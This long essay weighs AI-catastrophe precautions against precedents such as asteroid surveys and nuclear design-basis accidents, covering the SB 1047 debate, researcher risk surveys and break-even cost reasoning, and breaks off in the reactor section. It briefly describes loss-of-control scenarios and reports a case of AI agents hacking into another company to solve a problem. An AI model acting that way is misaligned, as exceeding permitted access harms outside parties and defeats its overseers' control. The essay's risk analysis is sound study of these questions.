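# Precautions against catastrophes that have never happened, and what they show about AI risk

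## What do the skeptics claim, and how do the precedents answer them?

In current policy debates, an AI catastrophe means an event in which artificial intelligence causes deaths or destruction on the scale of a major attack or worse, up to human extinction. It could come through misuse, such as a terrorist using an AI model to help build a biological weapon, or through loss of control, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. No such catastrophe has happened, but governments and AI companies are arguing over expensive precautions, such as testing models before release, guarding them against theft, and delaying or banning some of them.

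Skeptics object that precautions against an AI catastrophe demand a lot to protect against something nobody has seen (the skeptic's rule). Their opponents answer that societies already take precautions like this (the precedent argument). Governments fund telescopes to look for asteroids that might hit the Earth, regulators require nuclear plants to withstand the worst possible break of a coolant pipe, and health agencies store vaccine against smallpox, a disease that survives only in laboratories. The skeptic's rule comes in several strengths, and an answer that defeats one version may not defeat the others.

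### The rule and its weaker forms

In its strong form, the skeptics' rule is that costly precautions are unjustified until someone has observed the harm, or harm of the same kind. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described a crude but related argument he had encountered among AI researchers: machines have never killed millions of people, so by induction they never will. He thought it hardly worth refuting.

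More careful versions of the claim have appeared in political debates. In 2024 the California legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test such models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps against whatever they found. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), signed by a coalition opposed to the bill, took a position close to the strong rule. It called these harms "entirely theoretical" on the ground that nobody had yet used a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) to cause mass casualties.

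The best-known letter against the bill is harder to classify. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, sent it to Wiener on August 7, 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She seems to have objected to this precaution as premature and badly aimed, not to every precaution taken before a disaster. Some of her lines, taken alone, do state the strong rule. She found "little scientific evidence" that advanced models had led to mass casualties or harmful weapons, contrasted "hypothetical" risks with "demonstrable" ones such as discrimination and misinformation, and concluded that much of the bill lacked a "sound evidentiary basis". But she also argued that the tests and standards the bill relied on did not exist yet, and that it would discourage developers from releasing open-source models. Twelve days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024),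 writing to the speaker of the state assembly, recommended federal controls on the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Those controls are also a precaution, since they would help prevent a kind of AI-assisted attack that nobody has seen.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, denied that the risks were hypothetical, citing national security experts who thought current models were approaching a dangerous level of skill with biological weapons. He added that a legislature that waits for perfectly clear standards will never legislate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, faulted it for focusing only on the largest and most expensive models. He did not base the veto on the strong rule, and the newsletter Transformer quotes him as saying that "we cannot afford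 to wait for a major catastrophe".

A weaker form of the rule requires a credible probability instead of an observed disaster, so a skeptic who holds it could accept precautions against an event that has never happened. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024), an investor, supports new regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI", meaning the risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. He says discussion of these risks is still largely hypothetical. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a critical review of such demands, quotes a more radical version from the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that estimating the risk from artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI able to do most intellectual work), is not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate.

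Another weaker form of the claim is that precautions should wait until the dangerous technology exists. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the classic statement of it. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might become a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive work to do on it now. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he said, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he did not object to committees studying the matter, though he did not want to sit on one.

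Ng's remark makes two claims, that the danger is centuries away and that nobody can usefully prepare for it yet. The first looks weaker now, judging by forecasts from his own field. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, the date by which they saw an even chance of this moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in answers collected in December 2024. These dates are uncertain, since the same researchers gave 2098 when asked instead when every occupation could be automated. The second claim is more serious and does not depend on dates in the same way.

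### The precedent argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument has more steps than it usually gets in conversation:

1. Societies take costly precautions against large asteroid strikes, the worst reactor pipe break and the return of smallpox.
2. Nobody has observed these events.
3. At least one of these precautions is justified.
4. So a costly precaution can be justified before anyone has observed the harm.
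5. Certain features justified it, such as a known mechanism, a defensible estimate of frequency or a bearable cost.
6. The risk of an AI catastrophe shares those features closely enough.
7. So costly precautions against an AI catastrophe are justified too.

The first four steps argue by counterexample. The strong rule allows no exceptions, so a single justified exception refutes it, even one that doesn't resemble AI. A skeptic who keeps the rule has to say that asteroid surveys, reactor safeguards and smallpox vaccine are all a waste of money, or that the worthwhile ones cost too little to count as "costly". Both positions are consistent, but few people seem to hold the first, and the second makes the dispute about price.

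Another objection to the strong rule doesn't depend on precedents. As Transformer points out, we would ideally never get evidence of such catastrophes in the real world. The rule permits a precaution only after the catastrophe has been observed, and after human extinction nobody would be left to take it.

However, step 4 does not support any AI policy. It shows only that the absence of a past disaster does not settle the question. Reaching step 7 also takes steps 5 and 6, which require comparing AI with each precedent in the respects that made the precedent reasonable. These steps are easy to overlook after winning the argument at step 4.

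### Three senses of "never observed"

Step 2 hides an ambiguity. "Nobody has observed it" can mean that nobody has seen this exact event, that nobody has seen any event of its scale, or that nobody has seen any event of its kind. The precedents score differently:

- Nobody has watched an asteroid devastate a continent, but small ones have struck within living memory and the rock record preserves the impact of a giant, so people know the kind directly and the scale from geology.
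- No power reactor has suffered a complete break of its largest coolant pipe, but lesser pipes have failed, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were disasters of at least that scale that began in other ways.
- Smallpox has not returned since its eradication, but it killed people in enormous numbers for centuries beforehand, so only the return itself would be new.

All three therefore count as unobserved under the narrowest definition but none does under the broadest, which gives the skeptic a decent reply. The strong rule allows precautions once people have seen "harm of its kind", so the precedents comply with it if "kind" is read broadly. They refute the rule only if "kind" is read narrowly enough that a small meteor and a continental disaster are different kinds of harm.

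The generous reading creates a problem for the skeptic, though, because someone then has to decide what kind of event an AI catastrophe would be. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. That is a precedent if the relevant kind is "AI systems doing damage that their makers did not intend", but not if it is "machines killing people in large numbers on their own initiative". Statisticians call this choosing a reference class, the set of past events used to estimate how often a new one will happen, and the skeptic's rule doesn't help anyone choose.

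### Detected asteroids and undiscovered ones

Asteroids are the favorite precedent among writers on AI, who have used them to make quite different points. Arguing against Ng, Russell asks whether humanity would wait until 2068 to start on a solution if astronomers detected a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. The example works against the claim that a distant danger can wait, because the right time to begin depends on the lead time, meaning how long a precaution takes to prepare, as well as on the date of the danger. But the example takes the collision as given. Applied to AI, it assumes that superhuman systems will arrive and will be dangerous by default, which Russell argues for separately and most skeptics deny.

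In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) makes the comparison without assuming that the danger is certain. He imagines an inbound asteroid that half of all astronomers give at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Humanity would presumably rush to deflect it. Tegmark says half of AI researchers give AI at least the same chance, yet the response has been denial and mockery. He takes this probability from a survey rather than arguing for it, so his argument depends entirely on that survey.

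That survey was AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied, some only in part. Of those who answered the relevant question, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome described as "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The group told them to assume that machines better than humans at every task would exist at some point. The median answer was 5%, and a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero. So "half of AI researchers" should be "about half of the respondents", and human extinction was only one example of the outcome they were asked about.

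Other questions in the survey come closer to what Tegmark wrote. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median was 5%. It asked others only about cases where people fail to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%, so at least half of that group gave Tegmark's figure or a higher one. The restricted event cannot be more likely than the general one, and AI Impacts suggests that the discrepancy reflects random differences between the two groups or the common tendency to find a more detailed story more probable.

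The survey results have since moved closer to his claim. In the December 2024 round, according to Portfolio, the median probability given for extinction or comparable disempowerment was 10%, and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. But the response rate fell to 10%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that its staff hid the topic in the invitations and paid participants to avoid attracting mainly worried people. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her own invitation, suspects that junior researchers and people keen to be heard reply more often, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Neither point shows whether the estimates are biased upward or downward. Even if everyone had replied, the larger difference from the asteroid case would remain, because astronomers would compute their 10% from a measured orbit and revise it with each new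 observation, whereas the researchers gave a judgment about something without precedent.

Real asteroid programs spend money searching for objects that nobody has found, without a collision date or a probability of impact for any particular one. They assume only that dangerous objects may be out there, that a search can find them, and that finding one early would help. The AI counterpart is testing models for dangerous capabilities, which is a good part of what SB 1047 would have required. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* distinguishes substantive regulation, which restricts what companies may do, from process regulation, which makes them produce information. It argues that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner.

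This version fits the weaker forms of the skeptic's rule fairly well, since someone who demands a credible probability ought to want the research that might produce one. A natural next step is "if-then commitments", in which a company or government agrees in advance to have certain protections in place if a model shows a certain capability. Russell's point about lead time applies to these commitments too. Transformer warns that the protections may come too late if lawmakers start only when a model crosses the line and legislation takes another 24 months. The newsletter also concedes that tests for dangerous capabilities need to get much better. AI testers are less sure what they are looking for than astronomers searching for dangerous asteroids.

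### Expected loss and the break-even probability

How likely must a catastrophe be before a precaution is worth its cost? The usual starting point is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe in a given year and *L* the loss, so that the expected loss is *pL* a year. A precaution that removes a share *r* of the risk saves *rpL* a year on average. If it costs *C* a year, it pays for itself when *rpL* is greater than *C*, which means when *p* exceeds

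*p\** = *C* / (*rL*).

This threshold *p\** is the break-even probability. Suppose a program costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk of a $10 trillion loss. Then *p\** is $1 billion divided by $5 trillion, or 1 in 5,000 a year. The program saves more than it costs on average only if the probability of the loss is higher than that, whether or not the catastrophe ever comes. The cost *C* has to include benefits forgone as well as money spent, so it should count the lost innovation that worries Lofgren and Casado.

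The strong rule in effect sets *p* to zero until the first disaster, which a clean record cannot justify. If the risk were exactly 1 in 5,000 every year, about 15,000 years would have to pass without a disaster before that record became surprising at the usual 5% level. A few decades without an AI catastrophe are compatible with a risk well above the threshold or far below it.

A survey figure must also be converted before it goes into the formula, because *p* is a yearly probability. A 10% chance spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 950 a year. The Los Angeles Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, which is more than 1 in 95 a year. Both are well above the threshold of 1 in 5,000, but a skeptic who demands a credible probability does not accept these estimates, and the formula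 cannot show that they are credible.

Ng's second claim, that nobody knows how to work on the problem productively, concerns *r*. If the same billion dollars removed only half a percent of the risk, the break-even probability would rise from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50 a year, and if it removed none, the spending would not break even at any probability.

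## Why do governments pay to look for asteroids?

The break-even formula needs a yearly probability, and of the three precedents, asteroid impacts have the best-supported one. Astronomers worked it out by counting old craters and passing asteroids, and they calculated what a large impact would do. They had no disaster to count, and *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*, a chapter of NASA's 1992 report to Congress, noted that there was no fully documented case of a meteorite killing anyone.

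### How often asteroids hit the Earth

The Moon has the longest record of impacts. Its dark lava plains have collected craters for about 3 billion years with no weather to erase them, so the number of craters of each size gives an average rate of impacts over that time. The planetary scientists David Morrison and Clark Chapman and the psychologist Paul Slovic, who studies how people perceive risk, took their rates from this record in *The Impact Hazard* (1993). This average would be misleading if the rate had changed recently, and Morrison conceded in *Dealing with the impact hazard* (2002) that astronomers know little about how the rate varies.

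Telescopes give a separate estimate, based on the asteroids that exist now. Every count misses some because small, dark objects are hard to see, so astronomers estimate how many were missed. They can simulate a survey to find what share of asteroids of each size it would detect, then divide the number it actually detected by that share. They can also use repeat sightings. If a survey spots 100 asteroids of a certain size and 60 are already in the catalog, the catalog was probably about 60% complete for that size.

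Satellites and low-frequency microphones detect the smallest rocks by recording their explosions in the atmosphere. The largest rock to hit in a typical year is about 4 meters across and has the energy of about 5,000 tons of TNT.

A team of specialists put these estimates on one graph in NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003). With both scales logarithmic, the points fell close enough to a straight line for the team's purposes. That line is the size-frequency relation, the regular fall in the number of asteroids as their size rises:

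*N*(>*D*) = 942 × *D*⁻²·³⁵⁴

Here *N*(>*D*) is the number of near-Earth asteroids wider than *D* kilometers. Doubling the diameter cuts the number by a factor of about five.

To turn this into a frequency of impacts, the team considered only the asteroids whose orbits pass near enough to the Earth's to be potentially hazardous. These are about 21% of the total, or 198 of those wider than 1 km. Based on the orbits of the known ones, each has a chance of about 8.4 in a billion of hitting the Earth in a given year. Multiplying that chance by 198 gives 1.7 impacts per million years, or one every 600,000 years. For asteroids wider than 1.5 km, the relation gives 76 hazardous objects and an impact about every 1.6 million years.

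Recorded fireballs provide a test at the small end of the scale. Extended down to 4 meters, a 250th of the size, the same formula gives an impact every 1.4 years, close to the observed rate of about one a year. The formula is less accurate in between, giving about 96,000 near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 meters, whereas astronomers now think there are about 25,000. The team expected its formula to overestimate by a factor of about two, and one analysis of lunar craters had already suggested a dip in numbers in that size range. The extrapolation was off by a factor of about four even though astronomers can count asteroids and know the laws by which they move, advantages that have no obvious equivalent in AI.

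### When an impact becomes a global disaster

An asteroid's energy depends on its mass, which rises with the cube of its diameter. The object that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 was about 50 meters across. It released 10 to 20 megatons and flattened a huge area of forest. A 1 km asteroid arriving at 20 km a second would release about 60,000 megatons. But the area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its energy. Morrison and colleagues calculated that even 100,000 megatons would devastate only about 0.1% of the Earth's surface.

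A big enough asteroid impact would do global damage by throwing fine dust into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight around the world. An impact of about 100,000 megatons would affect the climate much as a very large volcanic eruption does. At a million megatons, less than 1% of sunlight would get through. A temperature drop of a few degrees lasting many months would ruin harvests, and few countries store a year's supply of food.

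Morrison and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity. They set the threshold at 500,000 megatons, but thought the true figure might be ten times lower or higher. They estimated that an impact at least this large happens about once every 500,000 years and assumed it would kill 1.5 billion people, which averages 3,000 deaths a year. Including tsunamis from ocean impacts, they put a person's lifetime risk of dying from an impact at about 1 in 20,000, with a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000.

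Chapman and Morrison published similar figures in *Nature* in 1994. Ball's *Beware bolts from the blue* repeated their most memorable comparison, that a person is as likely to die from an impact as in a plane crash. The comparison is correct as an average but can mislead, because planes crash every year, whereas the asteroid figure combines hundreds of thousands of years in which almost nobody dies with one year in which more than a billion people do. It will not persuade someone who distrusts averages of that kind.

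The averages did help to decide what to look for. Impacts like Tunguska account for only tens of expected deaths a year, because most of them strike empty land or sea. An asteroid like the one that ended the dinosaurs would kill nearly everyone, but such impacts are so rare that they add only about 50 expected deaths a year. Most of the expected deaths come from asteroids just large enough to cause a global catastrophe, and modest telescopes can find these. Sagan and Ostro argued in a 1990s essay that refining the estimates was well worth doing because it cost so little compared with much else that civilization does.

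### The 2003 cost-benefit study

By 2003 astronomers were well into a search for kilometer-size asteroids, and NASA wanted to know whether to search for smaller ones too. Its team first recalculated the global hazard. The team assumed that an asteroid about 1.6 km across would kill 10% of the world's population, rising to 90% at 10 km, rather than using a single threshold. On these assumptions, the expected toll before any search was about 1,000 deaths a year, with a range from about 320 to 3,100.

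The team then estimated the risk that would remain in 2008, when the search for large asteroids was due to end. Its central estimate was about 300 casualties a year, with a range of 81 to 1,105. More than half of these were people living where a wave from an ocean impact would reach. The team expected most of them to escape, but counted them all as casualties, as a stand-in for property damage. If a tenth of this coastal group died, as the team suggested, the expected deaths would be closer to 150 a year.

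A better search, costing between $236 million and $397 million, could cut the 300 casualties to fewer than 30. To put a dollar value on that benefit, the team used the value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death, and set it at a world average of $1.6 million. In all but a few of the lowest-hazard cases, the benefits exceeded the costs after the first year of operation. In the main case, every system the team considered returned at least ten times its cost within ten years.

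These results depend on the team's assumption that cataloging an asteroid would avoid the whole loss from it, because there would presumably be years or decades in which to deflect it. Nobody had yet moved an asteroid, and the team did not include the cost of doing so. In the break-even formula, this assumption means that *r*, the share of the risk removed, is nearly 1 for every asteroid found in time.

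### Whether calculation or visible events brought the money

Modern concern about impacts dates from 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid or comet had killed the dinosaurs. NASA held a workshop on the danger in Snowmass, Colorado, in 1981. Nobody published its proceedings, but according to Morrison and colleagues, its impact rates and its account of how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe were similar to their own in 1993. The essential calculation was therefore available long before anyone searched for asteroids on a matching scale.

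Congress first asked NASA to study the asteroid threat in 1991, with Representative George Brown leading the effort, according to a NASA tribute to him. So the calculation had some political effect before anyone had seen a large impact. The resulting report proposed Spaceguard, a network of six telescopes to find asteroids at least 1 km wide, but NASA did not build it.

In July 1994, astronomers watched fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a short history by the agency, credits the collision with giving "significant impetus" to the program that followed. Brown's committee pressed NASA again after the collision. Then, in March 1998, an astronomer announced that an asteroid about a mile wide, 1997 XF11, might hit the Earth in 2028. The story dominated the news for a day before other astronomers corrected it. That year NASA took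 on a request from Congress to find 90% of near-Earth objects larger than 1 km within ten years. It also set up an office at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory to help, as *Twenty years of planetary defense* (2018) describes. In *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* (1998), Chapman told a House subcommittee that people should think about the danger but could "still sleep well at night".

The search was cheap. NASA was spending about $3.5 million a year on it in 2003, and it reached the 90% goal at the end of 2010, about two years late. The search also produced alarming news. A U.S. House of Representatives hearing paper from around 2002 attributed the growing attention partly to close encounters with asteroids that the survey had discovered. Such asteroids had always passed by, but the survey made the public aware of them.

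In the summer of 2003, two documents published within seven weeks of each other called for a larger search. The NASA study included tables of expected casualties, while *An Open Letter to Congress on Near Earth Objects* (2003) cited a fireball over Siberia in 1947 and the comet that struck Jupiter. Congress took its target from the NASA study, which had proposed looking for objects at least 140 meters wide. In June 2005, the House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005) recommended a new survey, and the law that passed that year directed NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects of at least that size by 2020.

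The law was at first largely unfunded. NASA's budget for near-Earth objects was still only about $4 million in 2009. It rose to about $20 million in 2012, when the Obama administration was planning to send astronauts to an asteroid, and to about $40 million in 2014. On February 15, 2013, an asteroid about 20 meters wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Nobody detected it beforehand because it approached from the direction of the Sun. It injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass, and killed no one. The explosion may have contributed to the 2014 budget increase, but it cannot explain the one in 2012.

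This record suggests that calculation determined what to look for and how large the search should be, but most of the money came only after more vivid events. The comet and the Chelyabinsk explosion were precursors, meaning smaller or partial events that show some of the steps leading to a catastrophe. Scientists learned something from them about the effects of impacts but very little about how often a kilometer-size asteroid hits the Earth. A skeptic could fairly say that politicians followed the skeptic's rule more closely than the astronomers did. But even the politicians committed to the 1998 goal after a comet's collision with Jupiter and a false alarm, without any recorded death from an impact on Earth.

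Few governments were paying for these surveys. A few years after the 2005 law, the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* found that the United States was the only country with an operating survey.

### The unfinished search for 140-meter asteroids

NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin. By 2025 astronomers had found about 11,000 of the estimated 25,000 near-Earth asteroids at least 140 meters wide. An asteroid this size could destroy a large city or a small country but would not darken the whole planet. NASA had a second team update the 2003 study, and the team's chair, Grant Stokes, reported that 140 meters was still the critical size.

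NASA hopes to finish the search mainly with NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat instead of reflected sunlight, which makes dark ones easier to find. It will also search parts of the sky too close to the Sun for ground telescopes, which is the direction the Chelyabinsk object came from. NASA has planned to launch it no earlier than September 2027 and expects it to take about a decade to bring the share of asteroids found close to 90%.

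In 2022 NASA cut its funding request for the NEO Surveyor telescope and delayed the launch by two years. Later that year it committed to a total cost of about $1.2 billion, well above the most expensive option the 2003 team recommended, even after adjusting for inflation. The case for the search is weaker than it looked in 2003, because there are fewer asteroids to find than the team thought and finding them costs more, though the original margin of benefits over costs was wide. In the mid-2020s NASA requested less than $300 million a year for all of planetary defense, around 1% of its budget, and NEO Surveyor took the largest share of that.

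### How finding an asteroid changes the risk

Most of the benefit of a search comes from ruling out impacts. On the 2003 figures, the chance that an asteroid at least 1 km wide will hit the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 6,000, so a complete search would almost certainly find that none will. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit well enough to rule out a collision, they can stop counting it as a risk, and the remaining risk comes from the objects they have not found.

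NASA's team used this reasoning to project the effect of the first survey. Its central estimate of expected deaths from global disasters fell from about 1,000 a year before any search to about 90 after it, even though no asteroid had changed course. If the survey had found one heading for the Earth, the estimate would have risen sharply, and the world would have had years to do something about it.

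The same thing happens on a small scale with a single asteroid. Suppose astronomers know only that it will pass somewhere along a strip 400,000 km long that includes the Earth. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so if every position is equally likely, the chance of a collision is about 3%. More observations might halve the strip. If the shorter strip still includes the Earth, the chance doubles to about 6%; otherwise it drops to zero. When an asteroid is going to miss narrowly, the estimated probability of a collision often rises for a while and then falls sharply.

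A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, and astronomers soon found that it might hit the Earth on December 22, 2032. They thought it was between 40 and 90 meters wide, large enough to devastate a city. The estimated probability of impact rose to about 3% on February 18, 2025, the highest on record for an object of that size. Within a week, better measurements of the orbit had lowered it to a few thousandths of 1%. The 3% estimate was not a mistake, since about 32 of every 33 asteroids with that estimate should miss.

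### Testing the safeguard

A search reduces the harm only if people can act on what it finds. They could evacuate the area threatened by a small asteroid, but a large one would have to be deflected. On September 26, 2022, NASA tested one way to do this by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 151 meters wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. DART weighed about 500 kg and was traveling at 6.1 km a second, according to ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026).

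Before the crash, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit. Telescopes on Earth showed that DART had shortened this by 33 minutes, or nearly 5%, much more than had been predicted in simulations. The spacecraft's momentum accounted for only part of the change. The collision also threw rubble back the way DART had come, and the recoil gave Dimorphos an extra push. The size of that extra push depends on what an asteroid is made of and how loosely it holds together, which are hard to determine with telescopes.

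To find out, the European Space Agency sent a second spacecraft, Hera, whose first results came out on November 25, 2026. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that the impact flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater spanning its entire width and left the asteroid tumbling. Hundreds of boulders a few meters wide are orbiting the pair. The rest of the surface looks much as it did in DART's last pictures.

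Scientists had not agreed on what Hera would find. Simulations in *Physical properties of asteroid Dimorphos as derived from the DART impact* (2024) suggested that the collision deformed and resurfaced the whole asteroid, and that Hera might see a changed shape instead of a well-defined crater. Hera found both a crater and a change of shape, but the untouched boulder fields seem hard to reconcile with a fully resurfaced asteroid. These are early impressions from images in which each pixel covers about 3 meters. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026), the team still has to measure the crater and the mass of Dimorphos, which it needs to calculate how much momentum the collision transferred. Hera is due to release two small satellites in January 2027, one carrying a radar to look inside Dimorphos.

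The test cost $330 million for DART and €360 million for Hera, according to Physics World's *European Space Agency launches Hera mission to investigate asteroid 'crash-scene'*. Together the two missions cost more than the most expensive search the 2003 team recommended, even allowing for inflation, but they provided evidence for the team's assumption about deflection. That evidence is strongest for asteroids like Dimorphos. An asteroid 1 km wide would have about 290 times the mass, so the same spacecraft would change its speed by only about 1/290 as much. Deflecting it would take many such collisions or a more powerful method, and a small push has to come many years before an asteroid would hit Earth to move it far enough off course.

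## How did nuclear engineers choose which accidents to design against?

The engineers who designed the first commercial reactors had hardly any operating record from which to estimate how often accidents would happen. They mostly set frequency aside and designed the plant to survive the worst accident they considered credible. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor safety from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1975, calls this a design-basis accident. The NRC's glossary entry *Design-basis accident* defines it as a postulated accident that a plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect public health and safety.

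The standard case is the sudden and complete break of a reactor's largest coolant pipe. This has never happened in a commercial power reactor, but it became the main accident that American engineers had to design safety systems to handle.

### What a large pipe break would do

In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type, pumps drive water past the uranium fuel at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps the water liquid at around 300°C. If the largest pipe snaps in two, water pours out of both ends. Engineers call this a double-ended break. The pressure collapses, much of the water flashes into steam, and the reactor loses most of its water in under a minute. The chain reaction stops because it needs the water to slow down neutrons, but the fuel keeps producing heat as the radioactive atoms in it decay. A reactor that was making 3,000 megawatts of heat still makes about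 200 megawatts just after the chain reaction stops and about 40 megawatts an hour later.

The emergency core cooling system has to replace the water before this heat wrecks the fuel. Tanks under gas pressure empty into the reactor automatically, and then pumps take over. When the pumps' supply runs low, they draw spilled water from the bottom of the containment building and return it to the reactor. The containment building is the strong shell around the reactor.

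The main worry is the cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tubes that hold the uranium. Very hot zirconium reacts with steam, which gives off hydrogen and more heat and leaves the metal brittle. Brittle tubes can shatter when cold water reaches them, and a heap of broken fuel is much harder to cool than a neat bundle of rods. Section 50.46 of the US nuclear regulations, eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, therefore sets these conditions:

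- The hottest cladding must stay at or below 2,200°F (1,204°C).
- Oxidation must nowhere use up more than 17% of the cladding's thickness.
- The reaction with steam must produce no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- The core must keep a shape that water can cool.
- The system must go on removing the decay heat for as long as necessary.

A plant's owner shows by calculation that the plant meets the emergency cooling criteria for pipe breaks of many sizes and in many places. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* (2026) explains that the temperature and oxidation limits began as indirect ways to ensure that the core could still be cooled. People still argue over these limits. The NRC's *Technical Safety Analysis of PRM-50-93/95* responds to a petitioner who claimed in 2009 that the 2,200°F limit was not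 cautious enough. Another petition, summarized in the Federal Register, proposed replacing both limits with a cap on the share of fuel rods that may burst.

Federal rules have required protection against these events since 1974, even though the regulation describes them as "hypothetical accidents". Lofgren used the same adjective in arguing against SB 1047.

### A worst case without a frequency

The NRC's *No Undue Risk*, a history of reactor safety, divides risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. In the 1960s engineers had neither the data nor the computers to calculate how likely an accident was. They either judged the likelihood without numbers or assumed that the accident would happen, and then worked out whether the plant could withstand it.

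Engineers based the choice partly on physical limits. The worst possible leak in the piping is a double-ended break of the largest pipe, in which the pipe is completely severed and water escapes from both ends. A rupture of the steel vessel that holds the core would be worse, since no emergency system could keep the vessel full of water, but engineers left that out because they thought such a thick vessel was very unlikely to fail. In its glossary entry *Beyond design-basis accidents*, the NRC says that such accidents are possible but "judged to be too unlikely" for full consideration in the design. Engineers therefore relied on judgments of probability to decide which accidents were credible, but did not express those judgments as numbers.

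Early attempts to estimate the probability of a major accident show why. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory produced WASH-740, a study of how bad a reactor accident could be. It assumed a sudden loss of coolant followed by the failure of both the emergency cooling and the containment, and estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that an update in the mid-1960s raised the estimate to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown. A contractor working from very limited operating data could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate, partly based on judgment, put the probability between one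 in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. Regulators found these numbers useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

The break-even formula gives very different results across such a range. Counting only the $7 billion of property damage, a probability of one in a million gives an expected loss of $7,000 a year for each reactor, while 1 in 500 gives $14 million. A safeguard that removed the whole risk for $100,000 a year would cost far more than it saved on the first estimate and far less on the second. An engineer who waited for a credible probability would have had no basis for deciding whether to install it. The comparison is rough, since not every "major accident" would be as bad as the one Brookhaven imagined.

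Companies that stood to lose money from a reactor accident wanted protection before one happened. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, report that private insurers would cover up to $60 million per reactor, more than any other American industry could get, but the nuclear industry thought this was too little. In 1957 a General Electric executive told Congress that the company would stop building the Dresden plant in Illinois unless the government provided more coverage. Congress added $500 million, a figure one of the bill's sponsors chose rather arbitrarily.

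Some reactor accidents had already happened. In 1952 an accident wrecked the core of NRX, a Canadian research reactor. In 1957 a fire at Windscale, a British reactor that made plutonium for weapons, spread radioactive iodine over farmland. In 1961 a power surge in SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, killed its three operators. None of these accidents began with a break in a large coolant pipe, and they gave little evidence of how often one would occur in a power plant. But they showed that reactors could destroy their own fuel and kill people. A skeptic who reads "harm of its kind" broadly can count them as observations of such harm, though regulators designed against something much larger and quite different.

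### Testing the emergency cooling

Until 1966 the AEC relied mainly on the containment building to keep radioactive material inside if everything else failed. That year its advisers realized that the molten core of one of the larger new reactors might melt through the reactor vessel and then the concrete floor, an accident they nicknamed the "China syndrome". From then on, the best protection was to stop the core from melting, which after a pipe break meant relying on the emergency cooling.

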